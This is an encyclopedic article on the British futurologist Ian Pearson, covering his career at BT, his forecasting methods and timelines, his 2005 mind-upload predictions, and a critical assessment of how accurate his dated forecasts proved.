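# Ian Pearson: career from BT futurologist to founder of Futurizon

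## Who is Ian Pearson, and how did he become BT's futurologist?

Ian Pearson is a British engineer who became a futurologist, someone paid to study and forecast long-term change. He joined the telephone company BT in 1985, served as its futurologist from 1991 to 2007, and then founded Futurizon, a small consultancy. He is known mostly through the press and conferences, where he has talked for about three decades about future computers, jobs and homes. Biographies of him also claim that he invented text messaging and that about 85% of his forecasts come true. Both claims need checking, as do some smaller items in his CV.

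Pearson's early career is hard to check because most of what is in print about it comes from speaker agencies, firms that book lecturers for conferences, and their texts are plainly related. Whole phrases recur while the number of his television and radio appearances rises. Global Speakers Bureau's *Ian Pearson keynote speaker* gives well over 300, CSA Celebrity Speakers' *Dr. Ian Pearson* about 400, London Speaker Bureau's *Ian Pearson* over 450 and Speakers Den's *Ian Pearson* over 675. The agencies most likely all used a single biography, presumably Pearson's own, which he has updated from time to time. A date on which all four agree therefore has roughly the support of one source. Travolution's *Profile*, an undated article in the travel trade press, is somewhat better evidence because it quotes Pearson at length while he was still at BT. He was then fourteen years into the post, which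 suggests about 2005. Even so, its summary of his earlier career is worded much like the agencies' texts.

### From missiles to telephone networks

Pearson graduated from Queen's University Belfast in 1981 with a degree in applied mathematics and theoretical physics. He then spent four years at Shorts Missile Systems, the missile business of the Belfast aircraft maker Short Brothers. According to Global Speakers Bureau, his work there ranged from mechanical engineering to simulating battlefield strategy. Pearson has described the job as designing missile systems for the far future, mostly by computer modelling. He has also said that such work requires engineers to spend some time thinking about who will want the product, as well as about the technology. By this account, his interest in forecasting grew out of ordinary engineering work.

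In 1985 he moved to BT Laboratories, the company's research centre at Martlesham Heath in Suffolk, as a performance analyst. A performance analyst works out how much traffic a network can carry, where queues form and how long messages wait. Two of the agencies still listed "The Performance of Computer Networks and Protocols" among his lecture topics after he had left BT.

Travolution reported that he went on from there to network design and evolution, cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things) and mobile systems. Speakers Den has "computer evolution" in the same place, which may be a copying error or may reflect a real interest. *Ian D. Pearson*, a biography on the site of the Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit he advises, dates his study of self-organisation and of evolving software and hardware to 1989. None of these accounts dates the individual posts,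 so it is not clear which he held before 1991 and which he combined with forecasting afterwards. Pearson recalls being in long-range network planning in 1991, and the new job began there.

### What a futurologist does

"Futurology" is a twentieth-century word, and "futurologist" means much the same as "futurist". Futurologists don't need a licence. A few universities teach futures studies, including Houston and Hawaii in the United States and Tamkang in Taiwan, but Pearson came to futurology as an engineer. He told Travolution that anyone of reasonable intelligence could do his job.

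Pearson described his daily work most fully in an interview with the website ITWales, which the researcher and blogger Nicolas Nova excerpted in *Interview of BT Futurologist Ian Pearson* (Nova, 2006). When Pearson learned what one laboratory was working on, he considered it alongside other laboratories' research and asked what products companies might be able to build from the combination in ten years or so. He then asked whether anybody would want them. His example of an idea to throw out was a fully networked home that let the owner close the curtains from the office. His forecasts therefore required both a technical judgment about what would be possible and a social judgment about what people would take up, and an engineer's training helps much more with the technical one.

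The John Lewis Partnership, a British retailer, also employs someone with the title Futurologist. John Vary, who received an honorary degree from Kingston University in July 2024, runs the company's innovation team and looks at how possible developments might affect society, business and technology (Kingston University, 2024).

Pearson, explaining to Travolution why a telephone company would want a futurologist, compared the work to driving through fog. The driver cannot see clearly and may misread a shape in the distance, but would be foolish not to look. The argument is fair, but it applies to any business. A telephone company has a more particular reason to look ahead, because its equipment is expensive and stays in service for decades. If it guesses wrong about what customers will want, or which kind of exchange will be obsolete, the mistake will affect it for a long time.

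### BT's planners before Pearson

The company had acted on that reasoning long before it hired Pearson. *Computing the Long Range*, by the historian Jacob Ward, follows a planning department inside the British telephone system from 1966 to 1981. The Post Office ran the telephones as a state monopoly for nearly all of that period. In 1965 its director general hired the American consultants McKinsey to review the organisation. McKinsey recommended a department that would plan six to fifteen years ahead and carry out studies looking thirty years ahead. The Post Office opened a small unit in 1966, which became the Long Range Planning Department in 1969.

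Roy Harris, the Post Office's chief systems designer, wrote the founding document for its planners in 1967. He held that the purpose of planning was "to invent the future, not to predict it". The Post Office could plan this way because it was a monopoly. It could choose a technology, buy it and install it, and customers had no other supplier. Ward argues that the plans also served to protect the monopoly. The Post Office worried that a rival network using packet switching, a method of sending data in small separate blocks, might take data traffic away from the telephone lines. Harris proposed instead a single computerised network for voice, data and pictures.

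Viewphone, a desktop videophone, was part of that plan, and it shows how an attempt to invent the future can go wrong. In 1969 the department thought it "virtually certain" that there would be demand for such a service. AT&T's Picturephone, launched in the United States in 1964, was a commercial failure, but the planners concluded only that the public was not yet ready. The Post Office began an internal trial in 1972, and its survey of the users, reported in 1976, found little enthusiasm. Seeing the other person had not improved the conversation, many calls were out of focus, and people had mainly used the screen to show each other written material. BT did not launch a videophone until 1993.

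The stakes were higher with exchanges. J. S. Whyte, who took over the department from Harris in 1969, developed a computer model to work out how fast to replace the old electromechanical exchanges over thirty years. Whyte took the cost and capacity of the new electronic exchange from figures that one manufacturer, the American-owned STC, had quoted for its own product. Every run of the model favoured replacement, and in April 1971 the Post Office board approved the purchase. Loud protests from two British suppliers, GEC and Plessey, led the prime minister, Edward Heath, to ask for proper scrutiny. Several reviews followed, and those by government bodies broadly supported the Post Office. But Whyte had given the reviewers only reports on how the model worked, not the model itself, so their approval means less than it seems to.

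After 1974 the department's interests widened, and its work began to resemble what Pearson did later. Of its 37 reports before that year, 32 had been about telecommunications technology. From then on, about 40% were economic or social forecasts. Joan Glover, a sociologist on the staff, analysed customer interviews and questionnaires and concluded that networked computers would make it easier for managers, professionals and clerical workers to work from home. In 1976 the department brought in David Probert, a Cambridge researcher, who built a model of the whole business that could track up to 180 variables over thirty years. When the government announced that the monopoly would end, Probert built a second model, which simulated competitors taking a share of the market, and BT used it to teach its managers how markets behave. BT was created in 1981, and the planners became Long Range and Strategic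 Studies, part of a new Business Planning and Strategy Department.

It is uncertain how much difference all this work made. Whyte's model clearly contributed to a very large purchase, but Ward finds it unclear how far the later social and economic forecasts influenced policy. It is also unclear whether Pearson owed anything to these people. Ward's history stops four years before he arrived, and Pearson does not mention the department when he explains how his job began. The history does show that BT's interest in the future predates 1991, as it had been paying people to think thirty years ahead since Pearson was a child.

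The planners, though, were a department that relied heavily on computer models and wrote mainly for colleagues and the board, whereas Pearson was one engineer who wrote and talked, often to outsiders. He had a decade of modelling experience and tried that first, but soon decided it was of limited use for predicting the future because nobody knows all the variables or the equations. The government had also privatised BT in 1984, and by 1991 the company could no longer decide the future of the telephone by placing an order, so it had more need than the old Post Office to guess what other firms would build and what customers would choose.

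### How the job came about

By Pearson's own account, he became BT's futurologist almost by accident. In 1991, while planning networks for the distant future, he found that he could write about "the futures bits" all the time without his boss telling him to get back to the engineering. He did not realise this was a profession until about 1993, when journalists began calling him a futurologist. He thought the title was much more fun than "executive engineer" and kept it.

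If that is right, the usual phrase "BT's futurologist from 1991" is not quite accurate. Pearson began the work in 1991, but the title came about two years later, from the press and not from the personnel department. His biographies disagree about how much of his job this work was, which fits that account. *Pearson, Ian*, the World Academy of Art and Science's directory entry, describes him as BT's full-time futurologist from 1991 to 2007. London Speaker Bureau says he was "doubling" as futurologist over the same years, which implies that he had other duties. Global Speakers Bureau gives him the role only for his last decade at the company, so from about 1997. The simplest explanation is that forecasting grew from part of his job into all of it, though it is unclear when. The story also relies on Pearson's memory, in an interview he gave after leaving BT. A staff list or an internal notice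 from the early 1990s would be better evidence.

Journalists helped shape the job. Reporters liked to telephone Pearson, an engineer at BT, and the company let him keep talking to them. By the time Travolution profiled him, his task was to inform both BT and the public about coming opportunities and threats. The magazine thought his most attentive listeners were large companies and governments, which are customers a telephone company would like to impress. The BT Technology Timeline, a list of expected developments that the company published and reissued over the years, also suited both BT and the public.

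### Degrees and fellowships

Pearson usually appears as "Dr Ian Pearson". The title comes from an honorary doctorate, and none of his biographies mentions a research degree. London Speaker Bureau and the Swedish agency Talarforum both say the University of Westminster awarded him a Doctor of Science degree in 2007. Neither calls the degree honorary, but Lifeboat Foundation does, and it prints "DSc(hc)" (*honoris causa*) after his name.

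The University of Westminster's *Honorary awards 1992-2009* lists eight names under 2007, but Pearson's does not appear there or under any other year. He may still have received the degree, since it is quite possible that the list omits him by mistake. Its compiler was not especially careful (the name of Shami Chakrabarti, the human rights campaigner, is misspelled), and the 2007 entries do not say what each person received. But the only support for the doctorate is a set of biographies that probably rely on Pearson's own account, and until Westminster confirms the award, writers would do well to attribute the claim to those biographies.

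His fellowship of the World Academy of Art and Science, an international association of scholars and public figures, is better supported, because the academy lists him as a Fellow in its own directory. The listing confirms little else. The short biography beside it repeats the claims about his inventions and reads like the text the agencies use.

The only evidence for three more fellowships comes from biographies of Pearson. Travolution listed him as a Fellow of the Royal Society of Arts and of the Institute of Nanotechnology in about 2005, and Talarforum and others add the World Innovation Foundation. There is no particular reason to doubt these fellowships, and not all of them are great distinctions. The Royal Society of Arts, for instance, accepts fellows by application and charges them a subscription, and it is unrelated to the Royal Society, the national academy of science. Lifeboat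 Foundation also describes him as a founding member of the Association of Professional Futurists, likewise without independent confirmation.

Biographies of Pearson disagree about his grade of membership in the British Computer Society. Quartz's author page, *Ian Pearson*, calls him a chartered fellow, as do London Speaker Bureau and Talarforum. Crisis Response Journal's *Dr Ian Pearson* calls him a Chartered Member, which is a lower grade. Lifeboat Foundation's biography calls him a "Chartered Fellow" in the text but puts MBCS, the letters for a Member, after his name. He is probably a Member, since people tend to be exact about the letters after their names and both biographies that print his use MBCS, but only the society's register could settle it.

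Pearson remembers his rank as executive engineer. Global Speakers Bureau's heading for him, "Former Head of BT Laboratories", can be dismissed, because the text below it describes him as a performance analyst and then a futurologist, and no other biography says he ran the laboratories.

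## What did he do at BT, and how did he make his forecasts?

In *Future shock*, an article for the Irish technology site TechCentral, Pearson described his job as tracking technology trends, trying to figure out what would come next, and then working out how it would affect business, society and BT's own position. He delivered his conclusions on request through C2G, a consultancy group at Adastral Park, BT's renamed Martlesham site. (Edge's *Peter Cochrane* gives the group's full name as Communications Consultants Group.) For at least part of his time as futurologist, most of the people he advised did not work for BT. His customers ranged from small academic groups to "global blue chips".

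Peter Cochrane, BT's head of research and Pearson's co-author for much of the 1990s, described what such a client might get in *British Researchers Plan Future Electronic Society*, an article published in about 1999 by AFCEA, an American military communications association. In one exercise, three senior people from the client company had to act as if it had just fired them. Three BT experts then joined them to design an imaginary company that would put the client out of business. Cochrane reasoned that firms watch for threats within their own sector, but the threat that puts them out of business usually comes from outside it. This gave banks a reason to consult telephone engineers, and Cochrane expected electronic trade to wipe out banks, insurance companies and bookstores. He doesn't say whether Pearson took part.

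Pearson also joined discussions of BT's own products, at least occasionally. In *Let innovators get on with it*, Shelley described a meeting with him and Terry Wood, a business manager at BT Retail. Wood said that a voice interface would be a great help in the company's business products. Pearson pointed out that filling in forms takes only a small vocabulary, so speech recognition should be able to handle it. The BT staff were enthusiastic, and Shelley thought he had just seen the start of a product range. A meeting with a journalist present is not the best evidence of how BT made decisions, but Pearson's remark shows that his job had a practical side.

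Talking to the press was another large part of his work. At a briefing for journalists at Adastral Park, which Silicon Republic reported, he complained that he could not use half the software on his own PC. He then divided the coming decades into phases, predicting that devices would disappear into everyday objects within five years, that the industry would concentrate on making technology simple from about 2015, and that by about 2050 people would live among layers of computer data laid over the physical world. After he left BT, Pearson said that he spent about a third of his time reading and researching, a third thinking, and a third sharing the results.

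### The calendar and the timelines

The best-known results of this work are long lists of dated predictions, most of which Pearson compiled with other people. Cochrane's *Publications* lists six papers he wrote with Pearson between 1992 and 1996, some with other colleagues as well. The first two were about the prospects for optical telecommunications, a subject close to Pearson's ordinary work on networks.

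In about 1994 the two men compiled a "technology calendar" from a worldwide survey of scientific journals. It covered roughly the next 25 years and went beyond telephones to include domestic robots, artificial eyes and magnetically levitated trains. They expected the average desktop computer to become a million times more powerful over the period, doubling about every fifteen months. The last entry was a direct link between computer and brain, still in development in 2025.

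"200 Futures for 2020" followed in January 1995, in the quarterly *British Telecommunications Engineering*. Cochrane's own list puts Pearson's name first, which suggests that Pearson did most of the writing, and records a "highly commended" award for the paper. It probably grew out of the calendar, since both put speech dialling in 2011. Cerillion, which sells billing software to telephone operators, reproduces some of the other entries in *Back to the Future* (2025). Pearson and Cochrane gave each of these a single year: 1999 for virtual reality in living areas, 2004 for computers faster than ten trillion operations a second, and 2023 for three-dimensional video conferencing. They also expected cyber-nations with real economic power and various forms of electronic addiction.

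By the time of the AFCEA article, which doesn't mention Pearson, Cochrane's office was keeping a newer calendar that ran to 2040. A short Tech Monitor item on BT's predictions for 2020 credits only the company's "scientists". A BT prediction from the 1990s may therefore not be Pearson's alone.

Pearson wrote some papers alone. *Technology Timeline: Towards Life in 2020* (Pearson, 2000), in the *BT Technology Journal*, set out a scenario of daily life. *What's Next?* (Pearson, 2001), in the same journal, discussed the disruption that future technologies might cause to telecommunications, people and the planet. It lists two references, one of which is *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. *Living in an uncertain world* (Pearson, 2004) discussed how people cope with change and concluded that the telecommunications industry was both a cause of the problem and a solution to it.

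Pearson compiled the lists with a new partner, Ian Neild, presumably the I. Neild who was one of Cochrane's co-authors on optical wireless links in 1998. Pearson and Neild produced a timeline in November 2001 as a white paper of BTexact, the name BT then used for its research and technology business. *2005 BT Technology Timeline* (Neild and Pearson, 2005) followed in August 2005. It lists the preceding timeline among its sources, along with the web, magazines, conversations with experts, and newsletters, including Cochrane's. Many of its entries clearly came from the late-1990s calendar, some with new dates.

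| Development | Calendar of about 1999 (AFCEA) | 2005 timeline (Neild and Pearson) |
|---|---|---|
| Computers write their own software | within five years | 2013–2017 ("most of" it) |
| Expert systems surpass human learning and logic | by 2010 | 2011–2015 ("average" human) |
| Machine knowledge exceeds human knowledge | 2020 | 2016–2020 |
| Thought recognition as an everyday means of input | 2025 | 2016–2020 |
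| Full direct link between brain and computer | 2030 | 2020s |
| Artificial brain | 2035 | 2040s |

The forecast date for software that writes software slipped by about ten years, while the date for thought recognition came forward by at least five. Virtual reality in the living room, forecast for 1999 in the 1995 paper, was now forecast for 2011–2015. Neild and Pearson did not explain these changes or mark which entries they had revised.

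### How he arrived at a forecast

Pearson followed research, combined it into possible products and kept the ones he thought people would want. He told ITWales that he judged this by second-guessing people, which "requires sitting around and talking about it an awful lot". He felt fairly certain that people would use something if they had good enough reasons to. According to Nova's excerpts, the only tools he thought useful for choosing among the products were everyday common sense and some business intuition.

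He admitted that he had stopped keeping up with the research in 1993 or 1994, within about three years of taking up forecasting. By 2006 he tracked only some key technologies.

The last step is to assign a date, and he explains this step least. In the 2000 paper he argued that if we know how fast many technologies are developing, we can anticipate what will become possible and when. This is reasonable for processor speed or memory, which engineers have measured for decades. It helps much less with an entry such as legal rights for machines, which has no known rate of progress, so the date has to come from judgement or from the previous edition of the list.

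Pearson had given up on computer models and preferred judgement, though he still did the occasional calculation. He thought the brain copes better with vague values and interactions. He has a point, since a model of the whole of society would need many invented numbers. But someone else can check a model by changing an assumption and running it again, and nobody could check Pearson's forecasts that way.

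In his blog post *The Future is 30 Years Away* (April 2010), Pearson tried to estimate how far ahead the method could reach. He returned to his comparison with driving through fog, where a driver can see a bright light from a long way off but makes out the details only when close. He judged visibility to be excellent at ten years and reasonable up to about thirty.

He got the figure of thirty years by looking at how long ideas had taken to become real. Apple had just launched the iPad, and he and his colleagues had been talking about a coffee-table tablet since 1991. He thought the iPad was still too thick, heavy and underpowered, and expected such devices to take another decade to match what they had imagined, about thirty years in all. He found similar intervals for virtual reality, genetic modification, car design and the law on assisted suicide. He reasoned that if most things people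 can imagine become real within thirty years, then most of what comes later is something they have not yet imagined.

Pearson picked the examples for this argument himself, and the exceptions he gave are large. By his count, satellite navigation took about fifteen years, androids and artificial intelligence had already taken more than fifty, and direct links between brains and machines would need about a hundred. He admitted he was only thinking out loud, and his thirty-year figure is best read as a rule of thumb.

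### What is in the 2005 timeline

The 2005 timeline is fifteen pages long and has almost no prose after the introduction. Neild and Pearson sorted several hundred one-line entries under 18 subject headings, in alphabetical order from artificial intelligence to wearable technology, and gave each entry a date window. The windows are five years long and overlap up to 2020 (2006–2010, 2008–2012, 2011–2015 and so on), then become whole decades, as far as the 2050s. This is more sensible than the single years used in 1995, because nobody can forecast to the exact year that far ahead.

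Some entries are technical, such as chips with a billion transistors (2006–2010), and others are social, such as the first divorce over a virtual affair with a computer game character (2008–2012). The list also includes population statistics and BT's own plan to complete 21CN, its new network. "Smart yoghurt", a colony of linked bacteria as intelligent as a human being, is listed for the 2020s. The active contact lens, which has a built-in display and which Pearson counts among his inventions, appears twice under different headings, both times dated 2011–2015.

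An addendum lists "wild cards", events that could happen at almost any time. Neild and Pearson took the idea from John Petersen of the Arlington Institute, an American futures organisation. Each wild card has an earliest possible year instead of a window. That year was 2005 itself for a comet strike or the collapse of the United Nations, 2075 for time travel, and 2100 for travel faster than light.

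Neild, who signed the introduction, called the entries "what we are predicting will happen", but wrote in the next sentence, "We are just saying they are possible, and listing some obvious implications." Readers could therefore take the list as predictions or as possibilities. Provocative entries were more useful than safe ones for starting discussions, which was how companies used the timeline. According to the introduction, people in workshops and brainstorming sessions would take an entry and argue about whether it was likely, or whether its date was too early or too late.

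This probably explains why the list is much looser than Pearson's description of his common-sense filter would suggest. He told ITWales that he rejected wacky ideas such as the fully networked home, but his and Neild's timeline from the year before has "SMS appliances" and "IM appliances" in the home by 2010, and "orgasm by email" by 2015.

### The care economy and synthetic intelligence

In the 2000 paper, Pearson wrote that by 2020 "synthetic intelligent life forms" would share the planet with us and might have legal rights. He expected them to match human intelligence overall before then, although only people would be able to do a few things. He also predicted that machines would produce most new knowledge, and that people would have to accept not understanding some of it.

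He called the result the care economy. As machines gradually took over physical and mental work, people would concentrate on the human side of their jobs. He expected a partnership in which machine intelligence would amplify even a small spark of human creativity. About five years later, he gave Travolution a harsher forecast with an earlier date. By 2015, people who did mental work at desks would be redundant because machines would do the same work for free. The remaining jobs would be hands-on ones that need contact, such as hairdressing, physiotherapy and teaching children.

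When machines can supply intelligence cheaply, the price of human intelligence falls, and whatever machines cannot supply becomes relatively more valuable. At the Adastral Park briefing, Pearson predicted that AI would be smarter than humans within ten years, and gave the example of a hospital in which the nurse becomes more important than the consultant. He thought society would have to consider seriously how to restructure the economy if that happened.

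This was a normal thing to say at BT. Cochrane told AFCEA that the company had cut its workforce from 242,000 to 110,000 in seven years and would cut it to 60,000 and then 30,000. A system he described as artificial life already managed half of the workforce, matching people to tasks by their skills, equipment and location.

The argument assumes that machines can't provide human contact or that people won't accept it from them, and Pearson's other forecasts make both doubtful. In the 2000 paper he thought that some of our friends might be synthetic and that we wouldn't necessarily know which. Five years later he and Neild forecast that AI teachers would get better results than most human teachers in 2013–2017, although teaching was supposed to be a safe job. He could have replied that people will pay for a human even when a machine is as good, as they pay for handmade furniture. That may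 well be true, but it would have to hold for a very large number of jobs to support a whole economy.

The 2005 timeline divides the rise of synthetic intelligence into stages, mostly borrowed from human careers. In it, an "AI entity" passes the exams British pupils take at 16 in 2008–2012, gains a degree in 2013–2017, and receives a PhD and a Nobel Prize in the 2020s. An electronic life form has basic rights by 2020. The timeline places an AI member of parliament in the same period, apparently before AI entities get the vote in the 2020s.

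### The Observer interview

An interview with the *Observer*, a British Sunday newspaper, made Pearson briefly famous well beyond the trade press in May 2005. AFP's *Death Could Be Averted By 'Downloaded Brains', British Futurologist Says* (2005) summarised it on 22 May, the day it appeared. Pearson said a conscious computer with superhuman intelligence would be possible before 2020. He predicted that by 2050 the rich would be able to download their minds into a machine, "so when you die it's not a major career problem", and that the poor would probably have to wait until 2075 or 2080.

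He based this on the speed of computers. Sony had unveiled the PlayStation 3 shortly before but had not yet released it, and Pearson put its processing power at 1% of a human brain's. He concluded that "PlayStation 5 will probably be as powerful as the human brain," according to VideoGamer's *Playstation 5 to be as powerful as the human brain*.

Willett explained in *Copying consciousness*, a newspaper science column, that Pearson was projecting the current rate of improvement forward. Pearson put the PlayStation 3 at 1% of the power of a human brain, and it was supposed to be 35 times as powerful as the model before it. If each new console improved by the same factor, the PlayStation 4 would reach 35% of a brain and the PlayStation 5 about twelve brains. Pearson claimed only that the PlayStation 5 would match one brain, which requires a tenfold improvement per generation. That was cautious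 for this kind of extrapolation, but it depends entirely on the 1% figure, and AFP does not report how he estimated it.

Speed alone would not make a machine conscious, so Pearson also relied on the premise that consciousness is "just another sense, effectively." He said that he and his colleagues were trying to design it on a computer. Travolution listed machine consciousness among his current projects, and BetaNews' *Excuse Me, I Have To Download* (2005) quotes him saying they were already looking at how to structure such a computer, but AFP reports no design. Many philosophers would dispute his premise, and Pearson acknowledged that not everyone agreed with him. One of his main reasons for wanting a conscious machine was to give it emotions, so that the computer flying his aeroplane would be more terrified of crashing than he was.

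Downloading a mind also requires a way to read the contents of a living brain, which faster consoles do not provide. Pearson seems to have been surer of all this in the interview than in the timeline he and Neild published three months later. The timeline has no conscious computer among its ordinary entries. Its wild cards include "self-aware machine intelligence", possible from 2015, and an "immortality chip" that lets people move into cyberspace, possible from 2075. By April 2010 he was describing conscious machines and electronic immortality as bright lights in the fog, still several decades away.

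The story spread within days. The Kurzweil Library's *Digital Immortality* (2005) carried it on 23 May. CNN also ran it, and early on 25 May ReturnOfDOOK posted CNN's version to a forum for fans of the musician Prince, under the title *Brain Downloads "possibly by 2050* (2005). Engadget's *Pearson sees downloaded brains in our future* (2005) made fun of it, imagining an afterlife of deadly frisbee games with Bill Gates as king. All these reports repeated one interview, so their number doesn't show how many people had examined the claim.

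Elon University later restated Pearson's forecasts for 2020 without his qualifications. Pearson had told the *Observer* that a conscious computer was possible before 2020, and had written in 2000 that synthetic life forms "may even have legal rights" by then. In a web page on the year 2020, Elon wrote that he projected robots "will be fully conscious" by that date, and that robots "are expected to be granted" their own set of rights.

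## How well do his forecasts and claimed inventions stand up?

In August 2005, BT claimed that its first technology timeline, published in the early 1990s, had been 80–90% accurate. The claim appeared in *BT’s Technology Timeline predicts what the next 50 years hold*, a press release for its new timeline. Pearson gave a similar figure in April 2010, when he estimated in *The Future is 30 Years Away* that an experienced forecaster can get 85–90% "about right" ten years ahead, at least in areas that depend on basic technological progress. The 85% figure in later profiles of him presumably comes from one of these statements.

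Neither statement comes with a list of scored forecasts or a rule for scoring them, and neither BT nor Pearson appears to have published either elsewhere. BT's release instead lists a few successes, including text messages, email spam and web search engines. If the first timeline was the calendar that Pearson and Cochrane compiled in about 1994, these are weak examples, because all three already existed in some form by then. The calendar also covered the next 25 years, so nobody could have scored its later forecasts in 2005.

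### Why the rule matters

Suppose a forecaster expects household robots by 2010 and they arrive in 2020. Someone who marks that forecast as correct is judging only whether the forecaster picked something possible, and much of any sensible list will come true given enough time. A company deciding when to replace its equipment also needs to know the date.

In *Predictions Scorecard*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks marks his own forecasts in public by a fixed rule, so readers can dispute the marks. He gives a prediction a deadline ("by 2018") or an earliest date ("not earlier than 2019"), then colours it green if the date held, red if he was too pessimistic and blue if he was too optimistic. The rule would suit BT's later timelines well, because their date windows have both an earliest year and a deadline.

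A forecaster's accuracy rate can depend heavily on who does the scoring. Ray Kurzweil, the American futurist, claims that 86% of his predictions have come true. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis repeated the figure, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. The programmer Dan Luu scored the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited and got 7%. The two counts may not cover exactly the same predictions, but the difference in scoring rules very likely explains most of the gap.

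Pearson is not on Luu's summary list, so the 7% is no evidence against him. The economist Bryan Caplan is listed at 100%, which Luu attributes mainly to very conservative predictions. A high rate can therefore reflect caution as well as foresight. Luu also found that poor forecasters seldom examine their past errors and instead pick out a few successes to sell their next predictions, a description that closely fits BT's release.

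Pearson's figure is quite normal for a futurist marking his own work. *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, a blog post by another forecaster, reports that 66% of a set of 1990s forecasts about 2025 were correct and another 22% were "essentially correct", for a total of 88%. Other people's marks tend to be lower. A reviewer on the blog Cold Takes credited the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov with getting about half of his long-range predictions right, and Robert Heinlein about 35%. The reviewer thought the record looked fine overall, but admitted that there is no clear benchmark for "fine".

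### Ten entries from 2005

The timeline Neild and Pearson published in 2005 is easier to test than BT's lists from the 1990s because it gives date ranges, many of which have passed. The table marks ten entries as of December 2026.

| Entry | Window | Outcome | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots that 95% of people cannot tell from humans | 2006–2010 | Judges usually took GPT-4.5 for the human in short text chats in 2025 | Later |
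| AI passes A level | 2011–2015 | GPT-4 got top marks in several comparable American exams in 2023 | Later |
| Machines write most software | 2013–2017 | AI writes most of the code at leading AI companies by 2026 | Later |
| People start to notice AI as a source of redundancy | 2013–2017 | A widely used count of US job cuts lists AI as a cause from 2023 | Later |
| AI member of parliament | 2016–2020 | None | Not yet |
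| World population reaches 7 billion | 2008–2012 | The UN marked the date in October 2011 | Within its window |
| Supercomputer exceeds one exaflop (a billion billion operations a second) | 2011–2015 | Frontier, an American machine, in 2022 | Later |
| Last call on the old telephone network | 2006–2010 | BT has set January 2027 for the switch-off | Not yet |
| Fully auto-piloted cars | 2016–2020 | Waymo opened driverless taxis to the public in Phoenix in October 2020 | Within its window |
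| Room-temperature superconductors | 2013–2017 | No confirmed material at ordinary pressure | Not yet |

Neild and Pearson score two out of ten if only developments that arrived within their predicted windows count, and seven if anything that has happened by now counts. Even seven out of ten is below BT's 80–90%. Pearson's own claim was about a ten-year horizon. Five of the ten windows had closed by 2015, and of those five developments, only the population figure arrived on time.

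Several of the marks are debatable. The entry for cars includes no requirement about where they must be able to drive. Waymo's taxis had nobody at the wheel but operated only in a limited area, so a marker who expected a car that could go anywhere would write "not yet". Nobody has counted all the world's software, so the mark for that entry assumes that the leading AI companies are representative of the rest. Rejecting both marks would lower the scores to one and five.

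The entry on redundancy could instead be counted as correct. Two Oxford researchers, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, estimated in 2013 that 47% of American jobs were at high risk from computerisation, and the figure got much attention. If "noticed" includes worry about future job losses, the entry came true within its window and the strict score rises to three.

For the chatbots, the best evidence is an experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego. Each judge chatted by text for five minutes with a person and a machine, then said which was which. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. The experiment is close enough to the test Neild and Pearson described to count as "later", though not identical, since a longer conversation might reveal more. Pearson's school exam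 forecasts had already begun to slip when the timeline came out. Jane Wakefield (2002), in *Peering into the future*, reported for the BBC that he expected a robot to have passed the exams for 16-year-olds by 2010. Three years later, the timeline gave a window that ran to 2012.

BT's worst miss was about its own network. The timeline's "last ever PSTN call" refers to the public switched telephone network, the traditional system of exchanges and lines. Converge Digest's *BT Sees Majority of PSTN Services on IP* reported that BT was preparing to divert some calls to its new internet-based network from October 2004, and planned to connect an initial 1,000 customers by January 2005. The timeline's entry was therefore more of a company schedule than a prediction, and BT will have missed it by at least sixteen years, even though Pearson could hardly have had better access to the people in charge.

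These ten entries were not picked at random, and half of them concern AI, which Pearson himself said in 2010 was falling behind expectations. Other entries would make the forecasts look better. Film companies did stop selling VHS tapes in 2006–2010, India's population did reach 1.2 billion in 2008–2012, and memory sticks did pass 100 gigabytes in the same period. It would be just as easy to pick entries that make the forecasts look worse. Neild and Pearson expected androids to form 10% of the population by 2020 and the British retirement age to reach 70 by 2010. They also forecast a sea-level rise of 15 to 95 centimetres for 2006–2010. The UN's climate panel had published that range in 1995 for the year 2100, so someone probably copied the figure without its date.

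In a proper test, two people would separately mark entries drawn at random from the whole list, using a rule they had agreed on beforehand. They would still have to decide how to handle "digital bubble", which nobody can mark, and developments that appear more than once.

### Dates and directions

Pearson could answer that the direction of change matters more than the exact year. He came close to saying this in his 2010 post, where he wrote that new things are usually "well expected in terms of kind" and only the specifics vary. He was most surprised by how few surprises there had been. He thought mobile phones had advanced much further than he expected and bandwidth less, while memory, processing speed and storage were about where he had expected.

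This is a reasonable defence of the timelines as material for workshops, and the lenient score gives it some support. It doesn't justify the accuracy rate, because getting 85–90% right ten years ahead is a claim about timing. On AI, his timing was wrong in both directions. The 2005 timeline was mostly too early, but in 2010 Pearson said some of the thinking machines imagined in the 1960s were still at least 20 years away, and computers that could hold a conversation arrived well before 2030.

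To his credit, Pearson has openly revised a date at least once. In *What Will Mobile Messaging Look Like In 20 Years?*, written for the messaging company Infobip in February 2020, he said he had predicted for years that mobile phones would seem old-fashioned by 2025. He moved the date to 2030, by which time he expected most of them to have vanished. According to KnowTechie's *Futurist says smartphones will be extinct by 2040. We’re calling B.S*, he later pushed the date back again, expecting new devices to start replacing phones by 2030 and phones to disappear by 2040.

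### The 1995 forecasts, thirty years on

In 2025, Adam Hughes revisited the "200 Futures for 2020", which Pearson and Cochrane had published in 1995, for the billing-software company Cerillion. He looked closely at nine telecoms forecasts and gave no overall score. Two of the nine clearly came true by their forecast dates. Supercomputers passed ten trillion operations a second before 2004, and Second Life, an online world where users could meet and build things, opened in 2003, two years before the date forecast for many people in different places sharing a virtual space.

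Most of the other forecasts were late or took a different form. Virtual reality had not become common in living rooms by 1999, the forecast date. Home computers that could answer questions in ordinary language, forecast for 2005, did not arrive until at least Apple's Siri in 2011, although the Ask Jeeves website had attempted this earlier. A single personal number for all of someone's phones and messages, forecast for 2009, never caught on, and in Britain the numbers set aside for it became notorious for fraud. Speech dialling became common, but the phone or a remote server recognises the words, not the telephone exchange as Pearson and Cochrane had expected.

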